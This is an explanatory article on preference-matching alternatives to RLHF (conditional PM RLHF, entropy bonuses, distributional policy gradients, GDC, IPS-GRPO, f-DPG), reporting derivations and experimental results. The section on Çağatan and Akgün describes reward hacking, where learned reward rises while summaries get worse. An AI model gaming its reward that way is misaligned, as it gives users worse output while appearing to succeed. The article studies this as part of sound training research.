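| Llama-2-7B | 7.15 | 5.48 |

OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random would give a perplexity of 50,272. The trained OPT model's perplexity had moved a long way toward that value.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that meaningless token sequences together have more probability than the sensible ones, as in the earlier example of ten good responses and a million poor ones. If so, the problem is the target distribution itself, and better optimization would make the text worse.

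The Llama samples in the appendix fit this explanation less well. They include a sentence about bird migration repeated word for word and the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. A policy spread over all token sequences would write random tokens and almost never repeat one word that often. Either the reward model gives such text a very high score or training ended far from its target.

### Conditional preference matching

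The practical version asks for matching only among responses that the reference model finds likely enough. The developer sets a threshold α. A response with π_ref(y) ≥ α gets the PM objective, r(y) − log π(y), and any other response gets the objective of standard RLHF with β = 1, which is r(y) − log π(y) + log π_ref(y). The optimum is proportional to

exp(r(y)) if π_ref(y) ≥ α,

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) if π_ref(y) < α.

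Xiao and colleagues prove that, for any α, the policy matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. The reference probabilities don't affect the odds between two such responses, which are exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The method is plain PM RLHF when α = 0 and effectively KL RLHF when α = 1.

The theorem doesn't determine how much probability lies above the threshold. In the first formulation, a small constant ε replaces π_ref(y) in the second line, and all the probability moves above the threshold as ε approaches zero. The version used in the experiments sets ε to π_ref(y), partly to make optimization easier and partly to keep the model near its starting point. Because π_ref(y) doesn't shrink to zero, a policy could match preferences perfectly above the threshold and still produce most of its responses below it.

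Xiao and colleagues tested conditional PM RLHF on a public dataset of human preferences about assistant responses, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used 20 percent of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40 percent for the reward model and 40 percent for training the policy with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

Their main measure is PM divergence. For each test prompt, they generate two responses, y₁ and y₂, and compute the policy's share for y₁, π(y₁)/[π(y₁) + π(y₂)]. The reward model's share is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is already divided by β. PM divergence is the KL divergence from the policy's share to the reward model's share, averaged over prompts. It is zero if the policy matches the reward model on every pair. Later sections cover other measures of matching error.

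The results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the value that the theory calls for, were as follows:

| Method | PM divergence | Perplexity | Mean length | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Conditional PM, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Conditional PM, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Conditional PM, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

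At α = 0.3, PM divergence is about 30 percent lower than under KL RLHF, and perplexity rises only modestly. However, the responses are more than twice as long, and the reported entropy is lower even though the objective includes an entropy bonus.

In their introduction, Xiao and colleagues give two headline results, a fall from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. They come from different settings. The Llama figure is from β = 1 and the OPT figure from β = 0.1, which in each case is the value with the largest relative improvement:

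| Model | β | KL RLHF | Best conditional PM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 (α = 0.1) | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 (α = 0.3) | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 (α = 0.3) | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 (α = 0.5) | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 (α = 0.3) | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 (α = 0.5) | 24% |

Conditional PM RLHF did better in all six comparisons, and at every α that Xiao and colleagues tried, but each setting has only one number, with no error bars. These results date from May 2024. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the paper has since appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

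### What the threshold applies to

The definition compares α with the probability of a whole response, and thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 are far too high for that comparison. Even if every token had a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. At most ten responses can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a typical chat prompt would have none. The objective would then match KL RLHF for practically every response, and changing α would have almost no effect. But in the experiments it had a large effect, with mean length going from 108 to 256 tokens.

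The training runs must therefore have used the threshold in some other way, most likely token by token. Xiao and colleagues don't say this about α, but they describe the KL penalty in standard RLHF as applying at each token, and a per-token threshold would fit easily into the same code.

Suppose that this is what happened. A token to which the reference model gives a probability of at least α, given the text so far, counts as common, and any other token counts as rare. Common tokens get the regularizer −log π and rare tokens get −log π + log π_ref. Adding these up over a response gives a target proportional to

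exp(r(y)) × (the product of π_ref over the rare tokens in y).

The theorem still holds for responses made entirely of common tokens. For any two such responses, the product is empty and their odds are exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). But few responses contain only common tokens. If each token has a 20 percent chance of being rare, a response of 100 tokens has only a 2-in-10-billion chance of containing no rare ones. At α = 0.5 the theorem almost never applies, because it compares two responses and, barring exact ties, at most one response can consist only of common tokens. Two tokens can't both have a probability above one half, so each position has at most one common token. OPT's best results at β = 0.1 and β = 1 both come from α = 0.5, so the theorem can't explain them.

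The per-token target explains the longer responses. The reference-weighted target includes a factor of π_ref for every token, so each additional token makes a response less likely. The per-token target drops this factor for common tokens. Suppose 60 of every 100 tokens are common, with a typical reference probability of 0.7. Dropping the factor then multiplies the weight of a 100-token response by 0.7⁻⁶⁰, or about 2 billion, and the weight of a 200-token response by the square of that. The odds of the longer response over the shorter one therefore rise by a factor of 2 billion, equivalent to a reward gap of 21. A 99:1 majority among labelers corresponds to a gap of only 4.6.

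People's preferences don't justify this shift toward longer responses. In several settings the mean length is 256 or 257 tokens, which suggests that responses were hitting a generation limit and would otherwise have been even longer.

The drop in entropy has a related explanation. Xiao and colleagues define entropy as the average of −log π(y) over whole responses, but their values near 1 are plausible only as per-token averages. If so, multiplying by mean response length gives a rough total of 113 for KL RLHF and 201 for conditional PM at α = 0.3. Total entropy therefore rose, as an entropy bonus should cause, even though tokens became more predictable on average.

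To see why the tokens became more predictable, suppose one token at a position has a reference probability of 0.6 and the others are all rare, with a combined probability of 0.4. Ignoring differences in what comes next, the common token now has a weight of 1 against 0.4 for the rest, so its probability rises from 60 to 71 percent. Xiao and colleagues similarly attribute the lower entropy to a concentration on text above the threshold. Longer responses and more predictable next words do little for a user who wants to see minority opinions.

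### How much matching the scores demonstrate

PM divergence has no upper limit, but its values can be interpreted by comparison with a policy that puts all its probability on one response of a pair. That policy's divergence is −log of the reward model's share for that response. The KL-trained Llama model's 2.23 therefore equals the divergence of a policy that always gives a response with an 11 percent share under the reward model. The improved figure of 1.57 corresponds to a 21 percent share, and both figures are far from a match.

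A policy could come close to OPT's better-looking score of 0.68 without any matching. The policy's shares, like the reference model's described earlier, are likely to be close to 0 or 1 for most pairs. If the reward model rated every pair as an even split, a policy with such shares would score log 2, or 0.69.

This matters because PM divergence can fall in two ways. The policy's shares can move toward the reward model's, or the reward model's shares can move toward one half while the policy's stay lopsided. If the trained policy generates the pairs and training makes its responses more alike in reward, the second change is enough to lower the divergence. Hitting a length limit could also lower it, since length can't make one response more probable than another when both are equally long.

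A more direct test would be to group the responses by the opinion or suggestion they express and compare each group's frequency with people's choices. This would also avoid the problem of paraphrases. The published measures don't include such a test, and only perplexity bears on the quality of the text. The measures support the modest claim that, on two small models, conditional PM RLHF brings pairwise scores closer to the reward model's than KL RLHF does. They don't show that the models express opinions in the right proportions.

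### Training without a reference model

The conditional method still uses the reference model to determine what counts as natural text. An entropy bonus alone might have been enough if it also protected against a faulty reward model. There is a theoretical reason to hope for this protection, since Xiao and colleagues point out that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case expected reward when an adversary can change the rewards within a fixed budget.

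Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, put entropy regularization to a practical test. They trained two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, using the policy-gradient algorithm RLOO. Some runs had the usual KL penalty. The others had no reference model and used the reward

r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y),

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's summary was better than a reference summary.

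For the 1B model, the supervised starting point won 30 to 35 percent of comparisons, and well-behaved KL runs won 50 to 55 percent. Every run with the entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ overoptimized, meaning the learned reward went up while the summaries got worse. Results were reasonable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but a run with an entropy coefficient of zero also won about 50 percent. The lower learning rate, rather than the entropy bonus, seems to have prevented overoptimization.

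The 2.8B model did worse. No entropy-regularized run beat the supervised starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas KL-regularized training worked at a rate 20 times higher with the same number of steps.

Çağatan and Akgün also tracked each policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It rose at first and then grew very slowly in a run with a well-tuned KL penalty, but kept growing almost linearly in the entropy runs. The 1B and 2.8B models ended with nearly the same KL divergence, yet only the larger one collapsed, so a divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for the other. Small changes in the KL penalty's coefficient could also lead to overoptimization.

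Entropy rose in the failed runs, while in the successful ones it declined and then stabilized. Çağatan and Akgün conclude at one point that entropy makes reward hacking worse, though their abstract reports only a correlation. The pattern fits their conclusion, but rising entropy could also be a symptom of reward hacking, because a model that has drifted away from natural text may become less certain about every next token.

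These runs are not a direct test of PM RLHF, because dividing by length changes the target. If a developer optimizes the length-normalized objective perfectly, the probability of a response is

π(y) = exp(|y|(r(y) + λ)/β − 1),

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with the same reward but different lengths generally get different probabilities, so no choice of β makes this a preference-matching target in general. The bonus is also weaker than it looks. For a summary of 50 tokens, a coefficient of β gives the log-probability of the whole response a weight of β/50, while PM RLHF needs a weight of one.

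The evaluation used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, so the win rates are based on one summary per prompt and don't measure the proportions in which a model would produce different summaries.

Even so, the experiments are relevant to PM RLHF because both methods lack a term that ties the policy to natural text. Removing the entropy bonus didn't rescue the 1B model at the higher learning rate, and strengthening it would reward the policy for spreading over the meaningless sequences that spoiled the plain PM runs. Çağatan and Akgün argue that the KL penalty works because, unlike an entropy bonus, it lowers the effective reward of text that is unlikely under the reference model, and does so more strongly the further the policy drifts.

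## Distributional policy gradients

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty each have a built-in target distribution. Distributional policy gradients (DPG) instead let the developer choose any energy-based target p(y) = P(y)/Z and train the policy toward it by reducing forward KL. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced the method. Early work, from 2019 to 2022, used small models, first recurrent networks that generated binary strings and then a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

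### From forward KL to a weighted update

Forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π(y).

Only the second sum depends on the policy's parameters, so the direction that lowers the divergence is

−∇KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) ∇ log π(y).

If a developer could sample from p, following this direction would be ordinary supervised training: draw responses from the target and make each one more likely. Parshakova and colleagues call this distillation. Sampling from an energy-based target is usually the hard part, so DPG samples from the policy and corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) gives

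Σ p(y) ∇ log π(y) = (1/Z) E[(P(y)/π(y)) ∇ log π(y)],

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. The factor 1/Z only changes the step size, so the learning rate can absorb it. What remains is REINFORCE with P(y)/π(y) where the reward used to be. This ratio is called an importance weight, and it is large for responses that the policy produces less often than the target requires.

### One update on three responses

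Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores P of 5, 4 and 1. The scores sum to Z = 10, so the target probabilities are 50, 40 and 10 percent. The policy currently gives 80, 10 and 10 percent. It stores one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Sampling response k changes its logit by the weight times (1 − πₖ) and every other logit i by the weight times −πᵢ.

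| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Policy probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight P/π | 6.25 | 40 | 10 |
| Average DPG step | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Average REINFORCE step with P as reward | +0.40 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

The average DPG step for each logit is Pᵢ − Zπᵢ, which is zero exactly when the policy matches the target. Dividing the steps by Z and adding them to the logits changes the policy's probabilities to about 72, 16 and 12 percent. REINFORCE with the same scores as rewards instead raises the probability of A above 80 percent and keeps pushing it toward 100.

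Updates from individual samples are much noisier than the average update. Eight samples in ten are A, and each raises A's logit by 1.25 when it should fall. The correction comes mostly from B, which is sampled one time in ten and changes the three logits by −32, +36 and −4.

### High variance and the proposal model

The variance of the weight is Σ P(y)²/π(y) − Z², which grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero for any response y in the target. If the policy gave B a probability of 0.1 percent, B's weight would be 4,000, and about 90 percent of batches of 100 samples would not contain B.

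This gets worse with length, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose each token multiplies the weight by an independent factor with mean 1 and mean square 1.05. Over 100 tokens, the weight's mean square grows to about 130, so a batch of 1,000 responses is about as informative as eight samples from the target.

Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting the on-policy version to converge, and suspected that the constantly changing sampling distribution was partly responsible. Their working version is off-policy. It draws responses from a separate proposal model q and weights them by P(y)/q(y), which leaves the average step unchanged as long as q can produce every response the target can. The proposal starts as a copy of the initial model and stays fixed until the policy predicts held-out data better than q does, at which point the policy becomes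 the new proposal. This check is repeated as training continues.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had no held-out data from the target, so they compared estimated forward KLs instead. The estimate needs Z, which is simply the average weight:

Z = Σ q(y) P(y)/q(y) = E[P(y)/q(y)],

with the average over samples from q. In the three-response example, a batch of eight As, one B and one C gives exactly 10, while nine As and one C give 6.6. Since Z doesn't change during training, Khalifa and colleagues average the estimates from all batches so far. The forward KL is then

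KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) E[(P(y)/q(y)) log(P(y)/π(y))].

Updating the proposal matters most when few texts meet the requirement. For example, a target might keep only the GPT-2 texts that contain the word "Vampire", about one in 10,000. While q is still GPT-2, these texts have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, so a batch of 2,048 contains on average 0.2 texts that contribute to the gradient. Khalifa and colleagues compared fixed and updated proposals on three words, and training was much slower with the fixed proposal, especially for the rarest word.

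The 2019 experiments tested DPG on random binary strings of length 30 that contained a fixed pattern. The researchers could sample from this target, so they could check DPG's accuracy against distillation. On average, DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was 0.4 to 1.9 percent higher than distillation's, depending on the amount of training data. In a separate check, the policy's cross-entropy was also extremely close to the target's. These results show that DPG can reach a target, at least for short binary strings.

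### Demanding a proportion outright

Khalifa and colleagues applied DPG to a problem they call Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), in which the developer specifies how often certain features should occur in generated text. For example, to make half of generated biographies about women, the developer could define φ(y) as 1 if biography y is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and require φ to average 0.5. Many distributions satisfy this constraint, including one that produces only two memorized biographies, one about a woman and one about a man, with equal probability. GDC uses the distribution with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref), so that the target keeps the reference model's fluency.

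Finding it is a standard constrained minimization. With a multiplier λ for the constraint and a multiplier ν that makes the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

log[p(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1 − λφ(y) − ν = 0,

and therefore

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)).

The constraint has become an exponential factor on the reference model. With several features, the exponent is a sum of terms λᵢφᵢ(y).

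For a single yes-or-no feature, λ has an exact formula. If the reference model produces the feature with frequency s, a target frequency of μ requires

λ = log[μ/(1 − μ)] − log[s/(1 − s)].

The biography model that Khalifa and colleagues started from wrote about women 7.4 percent of the time. Raising this to 50 percent requires λ = 2.53, which multiplies the weight of every biography of a woman by 12.5. The relative probabilities of any two biographies of women don't change. If a feature must always be present, λ goes to infinity and the result is the filtered target.

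The GDC target is the reference-weighted target with λφ(y) in place of r(y)/β. Pure reward maximization can't express a 50 percent requirement, but standard RLHF can, because the GDC target is the exact optimum for the reward λφ(y) with a KL penalty of weight one. Using this reward requires first finding λ for the given reference model, and GDC provides a procedure for that.

With several features, Khalifa and colleagues find the λs numerically. They sample 20,000 texts from the reference model and weight each text y by exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)). The weighted share of texts with each feature estimates that feature's frequency under the target. They then adjust the λs by gradient descent, reusing the same texts, until these shares are close to the desired ones.

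### Proportions attained

The reference model for the main experiments was GPT-2 fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Pronouns determined whether a text counted as being about a woman, and word lists determined which profession it counted as. For example, a text containing a word such as "chemist" counted as "science".

| Constraints | Feature | Desired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
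| One proportion | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four proportions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| All sports, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| All art, half women | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| All business, half women | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
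| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| All science, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every proportion moved toward its target, and the two reductions nearly reached theirs. The increases fell short, with the largest gap for the feature that was initially rarest.

Some of the shortfall may come from fitting λ. The procedure stops when the total squared gap between the estimated and desired shares drops below 0.01, so a single share can still be off by ten percentage points. A fit that started at λ = 0 and stopped as soon as it met this tolerance would produce a target with about 40 percent women, close to the policy's 36.7 percent. A later estimate is also consistent with a 40 percent target. Korbak and colleagues estimated the untrained biography model's forward KL from the half-women target as 0.39. If 7.4 percent of that model's biographies are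 about women, the exact value would be 0.41 for a target with 40 percent women and 0.65 for one with 50 percent. The tolerance can't explain the 20-point shortfall for science.

A separate experiment suggests that noisy weights aren't the only problem either. Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". These are true samples from the filtered target, so supervised training on them needs no importance weights. At the point of lowest validation loss, only 56 percent of the fine-tuned model's texts contained the word, and higher shares came with overfitting. With so few examples, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the network and how much to a lack of data.

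Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC's fluency with that of two other methods of controlling sentiment: PPLM, which adjusts GPT-2's internal activations during generation, and CTRL, a larger model that responds to control codes. When the aim was positive text, GDC's output had a perplexity of 13.5, against 29.3 for PPLM and 76.5 for CTRL. With a lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repetition, CTRL's perplexity fell to 26.8, and 78 percent of its texts were positive, compared with 56 percent for GDC. Perplexity was measured with GPT-2 small, which was also GDC's starting point, so the measure favors text that stays close to GPT-2. The comparison also lacks a figure for unmodified GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced fluency.

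The contrast with reward maximization is clearer. In a test where the goal was very positive text, REINFORCE with P as the reward produced the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of local journalism, in all 10,000 samples. PPO with a KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times and one other 3,560 times. The penalized objective's target distribution keeps GPT-2's proportions among very positive texts, and two sentences surely don't make up 80 percent of those, so PPO must have ended far from its target.

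### Adding a baseline

DPG looks like reinforcement learning with the reward P(y)/π(y), but it doesn't maximize that reward. The expected weight is Σ π(y)·P(y)/π(y) = Z for any policy that can produce every response in the target, so there is nothing to maximize. Korbak and colleagues explain this by writing out the gradient of a reward R_θ that itself depends on the policy's parameters:

∇E[R_θ(y)] = E[∇R_θ(y)] + E[R_θ(y) ∇ log π(y)].

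When R_θ is P/π, the two terms cancel, and DPG follows only the second. In standard RLHF the reward also depends on the policy, through the KL penalty, but the first term is zero on its own, so following the second does maximize the expected reward.

The DPG update has the same form as REINFORCE, so it can also use a baseline. With the average reward, Z, as the baseline, the weight becomes P(y)/π(y) − Z. The expected step stays the same because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

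In the three-response example, the weights for A, B and C change from 6.25, 40 and 10 to −3.75, 30 and 0. Sampling A now lowers its logit, as it should. The variance of the step, summed over the three logits, falls from 232 to 114.

For samples from a proposal, the baseline is Zπ(y)/q(y), which makes the weight

[P(y) − Zπ(y)]/q(y).

This weight is zero for every response once the policy matches the target. Without the baseline, individual samples would still change the policy even then, and the updates would be zero only on average. The average absolute weight, divided by Z, is twice the total variation distance between the target and the policy, so it can be used to track how closely they match during training.

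Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten GPT-2 tasks. These are six of their estimates of forward KL from the target, where lower is better:

| Task | Untrained | DPG | DPG with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always include "amazing" | 6.02 | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| Always include "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Always positive | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Half women | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Four topics, 25% each | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
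| All sports, half women | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

The baseline helped in every task except the sports task, so in nine of the ten, although Korbak and colleagues count all ten. It also kept the policy closer to the reference model in every task. The gain was largest with small batches. With 256 samples per batch, DPG with the baseline needed a million samples before half its texts contained "amazing", and DPG without the baseline never reached half. With 2,048 samples per batch, DPG with the baseline needed four million samples.

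The half-women task shows why one proportion is not enough to judge how well a model matches its target distribution. Plain DPG brought the share of women much closer to the required half, but its estimated forward KL was nearly twice that of the untrained model. Training must have changed other features of the text that the target distribution leaves unchanged. Repetition hardly changed, as the usual measures of repeated words within and between texts stayed within 0.01 of the untrained model's.

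The forward KL on the "amazing" task has two parts. With the baseline, 69 percent of the policy's texts contained the word, and the missing 31 percent contribute −log 0.69, or 0.37. The other 1.73 arises because the policy and the target give different relative probabilities to texts containing the word. GPT-2 has no such difference before fine-tuning, because the target keeps GPT-2's proportions among these texts. DPG made texts containing the word far more common but also changed their relative probabilities.

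These are all importance-sampling estimates, and some are clearly wrong. For "WikiLeaks", the estimate for PPO with a KL penalty is 0.00, but the true value must be at least −log 0.68, or about 0.39, because only 68 percent of that policy's texts contain the word.

### Dividing reward by an outcome's probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) presents a very similar update called inverse probability scaling (IPS), which applies to outcomes, such as final answers, rather than full responses. IPS replaces the reward r(o) for an outcome o with r(o)/p(o), where p(o) is the policy's total probability of producing any response that leads to o.

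As an objective to maximize, this would do nothing. The expected scaled reward is

Σ p(o)·r(o)/p(o) = Σ r(o),

which is the same for every policy that gives all rewarded outcomes some probability. IPS therefore holds the divisor fixed when it computes the gradient: it uses the current value of p(o) but ignores how p(o) would change with the parameters. The update that remains is

E[(r(o)/p(o)) ∇ log p(o)],

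which is DPG with P = r. IPS thus lowers the forward KL from the reward-proportional target r(o)/Σ r(o′), although the paper doesn't cite the DPG work. It proves directly that the policy converges to this target when each outcome has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient.

Suppose two correct answers, A and B, earn a reward of 1, and wrong answers earn 0. The policy gives A 60 percent, B 30 percent and a wrong answer 10 percent. Under expected reward, the average steps for the three logits are +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, so the gap between A and B widens even though both are correct. Under IPS, the average steps are −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, which move the policy toward an even split between A and B.

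Under expected reward, the policy drifts toward A only while it still produces some wrong answers. In the ICML paper's equation, the step for each outcome is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. If every outcome the policy produces earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the proportions stop changing. The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable even among equally rewarded outcomes is therefore stronger than its equation supports.

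Adding a KL penalty of weight β gives an update that lowers

(Σ r(o))·KL(p*‖π) + β KL(π‖π_ref),

where p* is the reward-proportional target and, for simplicity, each response is its own outcome. The policy settles between p* and the reference model.

DPG can compute π(y) exactly for a whole response, but it has to estimate the probability of an outcome. IPS-GRPO, the practical version, samples a group of responses and uses each outcome's frequency in the group as the estimate. In a group of ten with six As, three Bs and one wrong answer, each A gets a reward of 1.67 and each B gets 3.33, so the As and the Bs receive the same total reward. The mean of the ten rewards is 2, which is Z. GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so it supplies the DPG baseline without further changes.

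Counting outcomes also avoids the problem of paraphrases, since extra ways of reaching an answer don't increase its share. In one grid experiment with two equally rewarded outcomes, one could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus learned to choose the first almost every time, while IPS-GRPO chose the two at comparable frequencies. Within each outcome, IPS-GRPO still collapsed onto a few paths.

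The language-model experiments used Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, fine-tuned on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have several valid answers. Any valid answer received a reward of 1. Recovery rate is the share of valid answers that appear at least once in the model's samples. FlowRL is a method based on GFlowNets.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
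| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in coverage, averaged over five random seeds. But recovery rate doesn't measure whether the valid answers appear equally often, as the target requires. A test on grids with a known target measured the distance between distributions, which IPS-GRPO cut from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four.

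IPS-GRPO's results also depend on the group size and on ε, a minimum frequency that keeps the scaled rewards from becoming too large. Across fifteen combinations of the two on the causal task, recovery ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 percent, and the headline figure is the highest of these. That setting uses groups of 16 and ε = 0.2, so any outcome that appears three times or fewer in a group gets the same multiplier of 5. Only outcomes that make up more than a fifth of a group get a smaller multiplier. Among the rest, credit still grows with frequency, so the proof of proportional sampling doesn't apply.

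In drug discovery, IPS-GRPO replaced the learning algorithm in REINVENT. With 10,000 reward evaluations, it found 7,371 unique molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with REINVENT's 5,695. Above 0.85, it found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. On a task with stricter chemistry and 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478 above 0.80, while REINVENT found about one. It isn't clear that inverse scaling produced these gains. If nearly all 64 molecules in a batch are different, each has the same estimated frequency, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant, which GRPO's normalization removes. The switch from REINVENT's update to GRPO may account for much of the improvement, but testing this would require a run with plain GRPO.

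## Choosing the divergence between policy and target

DPG reduces forward KL and standard RLHF reduces reverse KL. Both measures are f-divergences. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) derives f-DPG, a training method that works for any f-divergence. In f-DPG, the target and the divergence are separate choices, so a developer can keep the target fixed and see how changing the divergence affects the trained model.

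### One gradient for every f-divergence

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f(t) with f(1) = 0. The divergence between policy and target is

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)).

The ratio t = π(y)/p(y) equals one when the policy produces a response exactly as often as the target requires, and f determines how much every other ratio contributes to the divergence. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. If the target assigns some responses zero probability, the formula needs an extra term, which is the policy's total probability on those responses times the slope that f approaches as t grows. For reverse KL, this slope is infinite.

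Only π depends on the model's parameters, so the gradient is

∇D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y) f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y)/p(y) = Σ f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇π(y).

The factor p(y) cancels, so the sum no longer requires samples from the target. Substituting ∇π = π ∇ log π gives

∇D_f(π‖p) = E[f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇ log π(y)],

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. This is REINFORCE with −f′(π/p) as the reward.

The table shows this weight for four divergences. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average. Each row includes a baseline that makes the weight zero when the policy and target give a response the same probability.

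| Divergence | f(t) | Weight | Policy at a tenth of the target | Policy at ten times the target | Target is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | p/π − 1 | +9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log(p/π) | +2.3 | −2.3 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | half the distance of t from 1 | +½ if π < p, −½ if π > p | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

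The learning rate can compensate for the overall size of the weights, so only the comparison within each row matters. Forward KL raises the under-produced response ten times as strongly as it lowers the over-produced one, while reverse KL does both equally strongly. Jensen–Shannon resembles reverse KL for under-produced responses because its weight grows only logarithmically. It resembles forward KL for over-produced responses because its penalty has a limit.

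A weight takes effect only when the policy samples the response, so a response's average contribution to the update is its weight multiplied by its probability under the policy. In the earlier DPG example, where a response has a target probability of 40 percent and a policy probability of 0.1 percent, this contribution is 0.399 for forward KL, 0.006 for reverse KL, 0.005 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.0005 for total variation. Forward KL therefore pulls the policy by far the most strongly toward responses it rarely samples, but it does so through rare, very large updates.

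### When the choice matters

All four divergences have their only minimum at π = p, so the choice between them makes no difference if the policy can represent the target and training is perfect.

When a restricted policy can't match the target, different divergences can favor different policies. In the two-peak example from the first section, the even spread is closer to the target than the one-peak policy under forward KL, total variation (0.32 against 0.49) and Jensen–Shannon (0.22 against 0.38).

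The choice of divergence also matters because training is imperfect, and divergences differ in how noisy their updates are and in the path the policy takes during training. Go and colleagues tested this with pretrained models that had the same architecture for policy and target, so that the policy could represent the target. Forward KL still lagged considerably, and its weights were highly variable. The policy trained with reverse KL lost much of its entropy early in training, then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution.

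Reverse KL need not cause permanent collapse when the policy has enough capacity, but it can. In Dymetman's 27-sequence example, training stayed collapsed at small β even after he lifted the restriction on the policy. This may be because his target gives almost no probability to most sequences. A pretrained language model probably has fewer such low-probability gaps between its likely responses.

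These results concern the divergence from a target. A KL penalty toward the reference model has its own direction, which is easy to misread from the code. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that GRPO's usual estimator of the penalty has the expected value of reverse KL but the gradient of forward KL.

### Alignment and diversity in GPT-2

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on a range of tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which was already a small, old model in 2023.

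One experiment on a sentiment task used the reference-weighted target with β = 0.1 and a reward of log φ, where φ is a classifier's probability that a text is positive. This makes the target proportional to GPT-2's probability times φ¹⁰, which is much sharper than a preference-matching target. A text rated 0.9 gets 357 times the weight of an equally likely text rated 0.5, whereas a person choosing in proportion to φ would favor it by only 1.8 to 1.

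Training with reverse KL, which is equivalent to standard RLHF here, produced the most positive text and by far the lowest reverse KL. But it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the model moved far from GPT-2 and had low entropy. Training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

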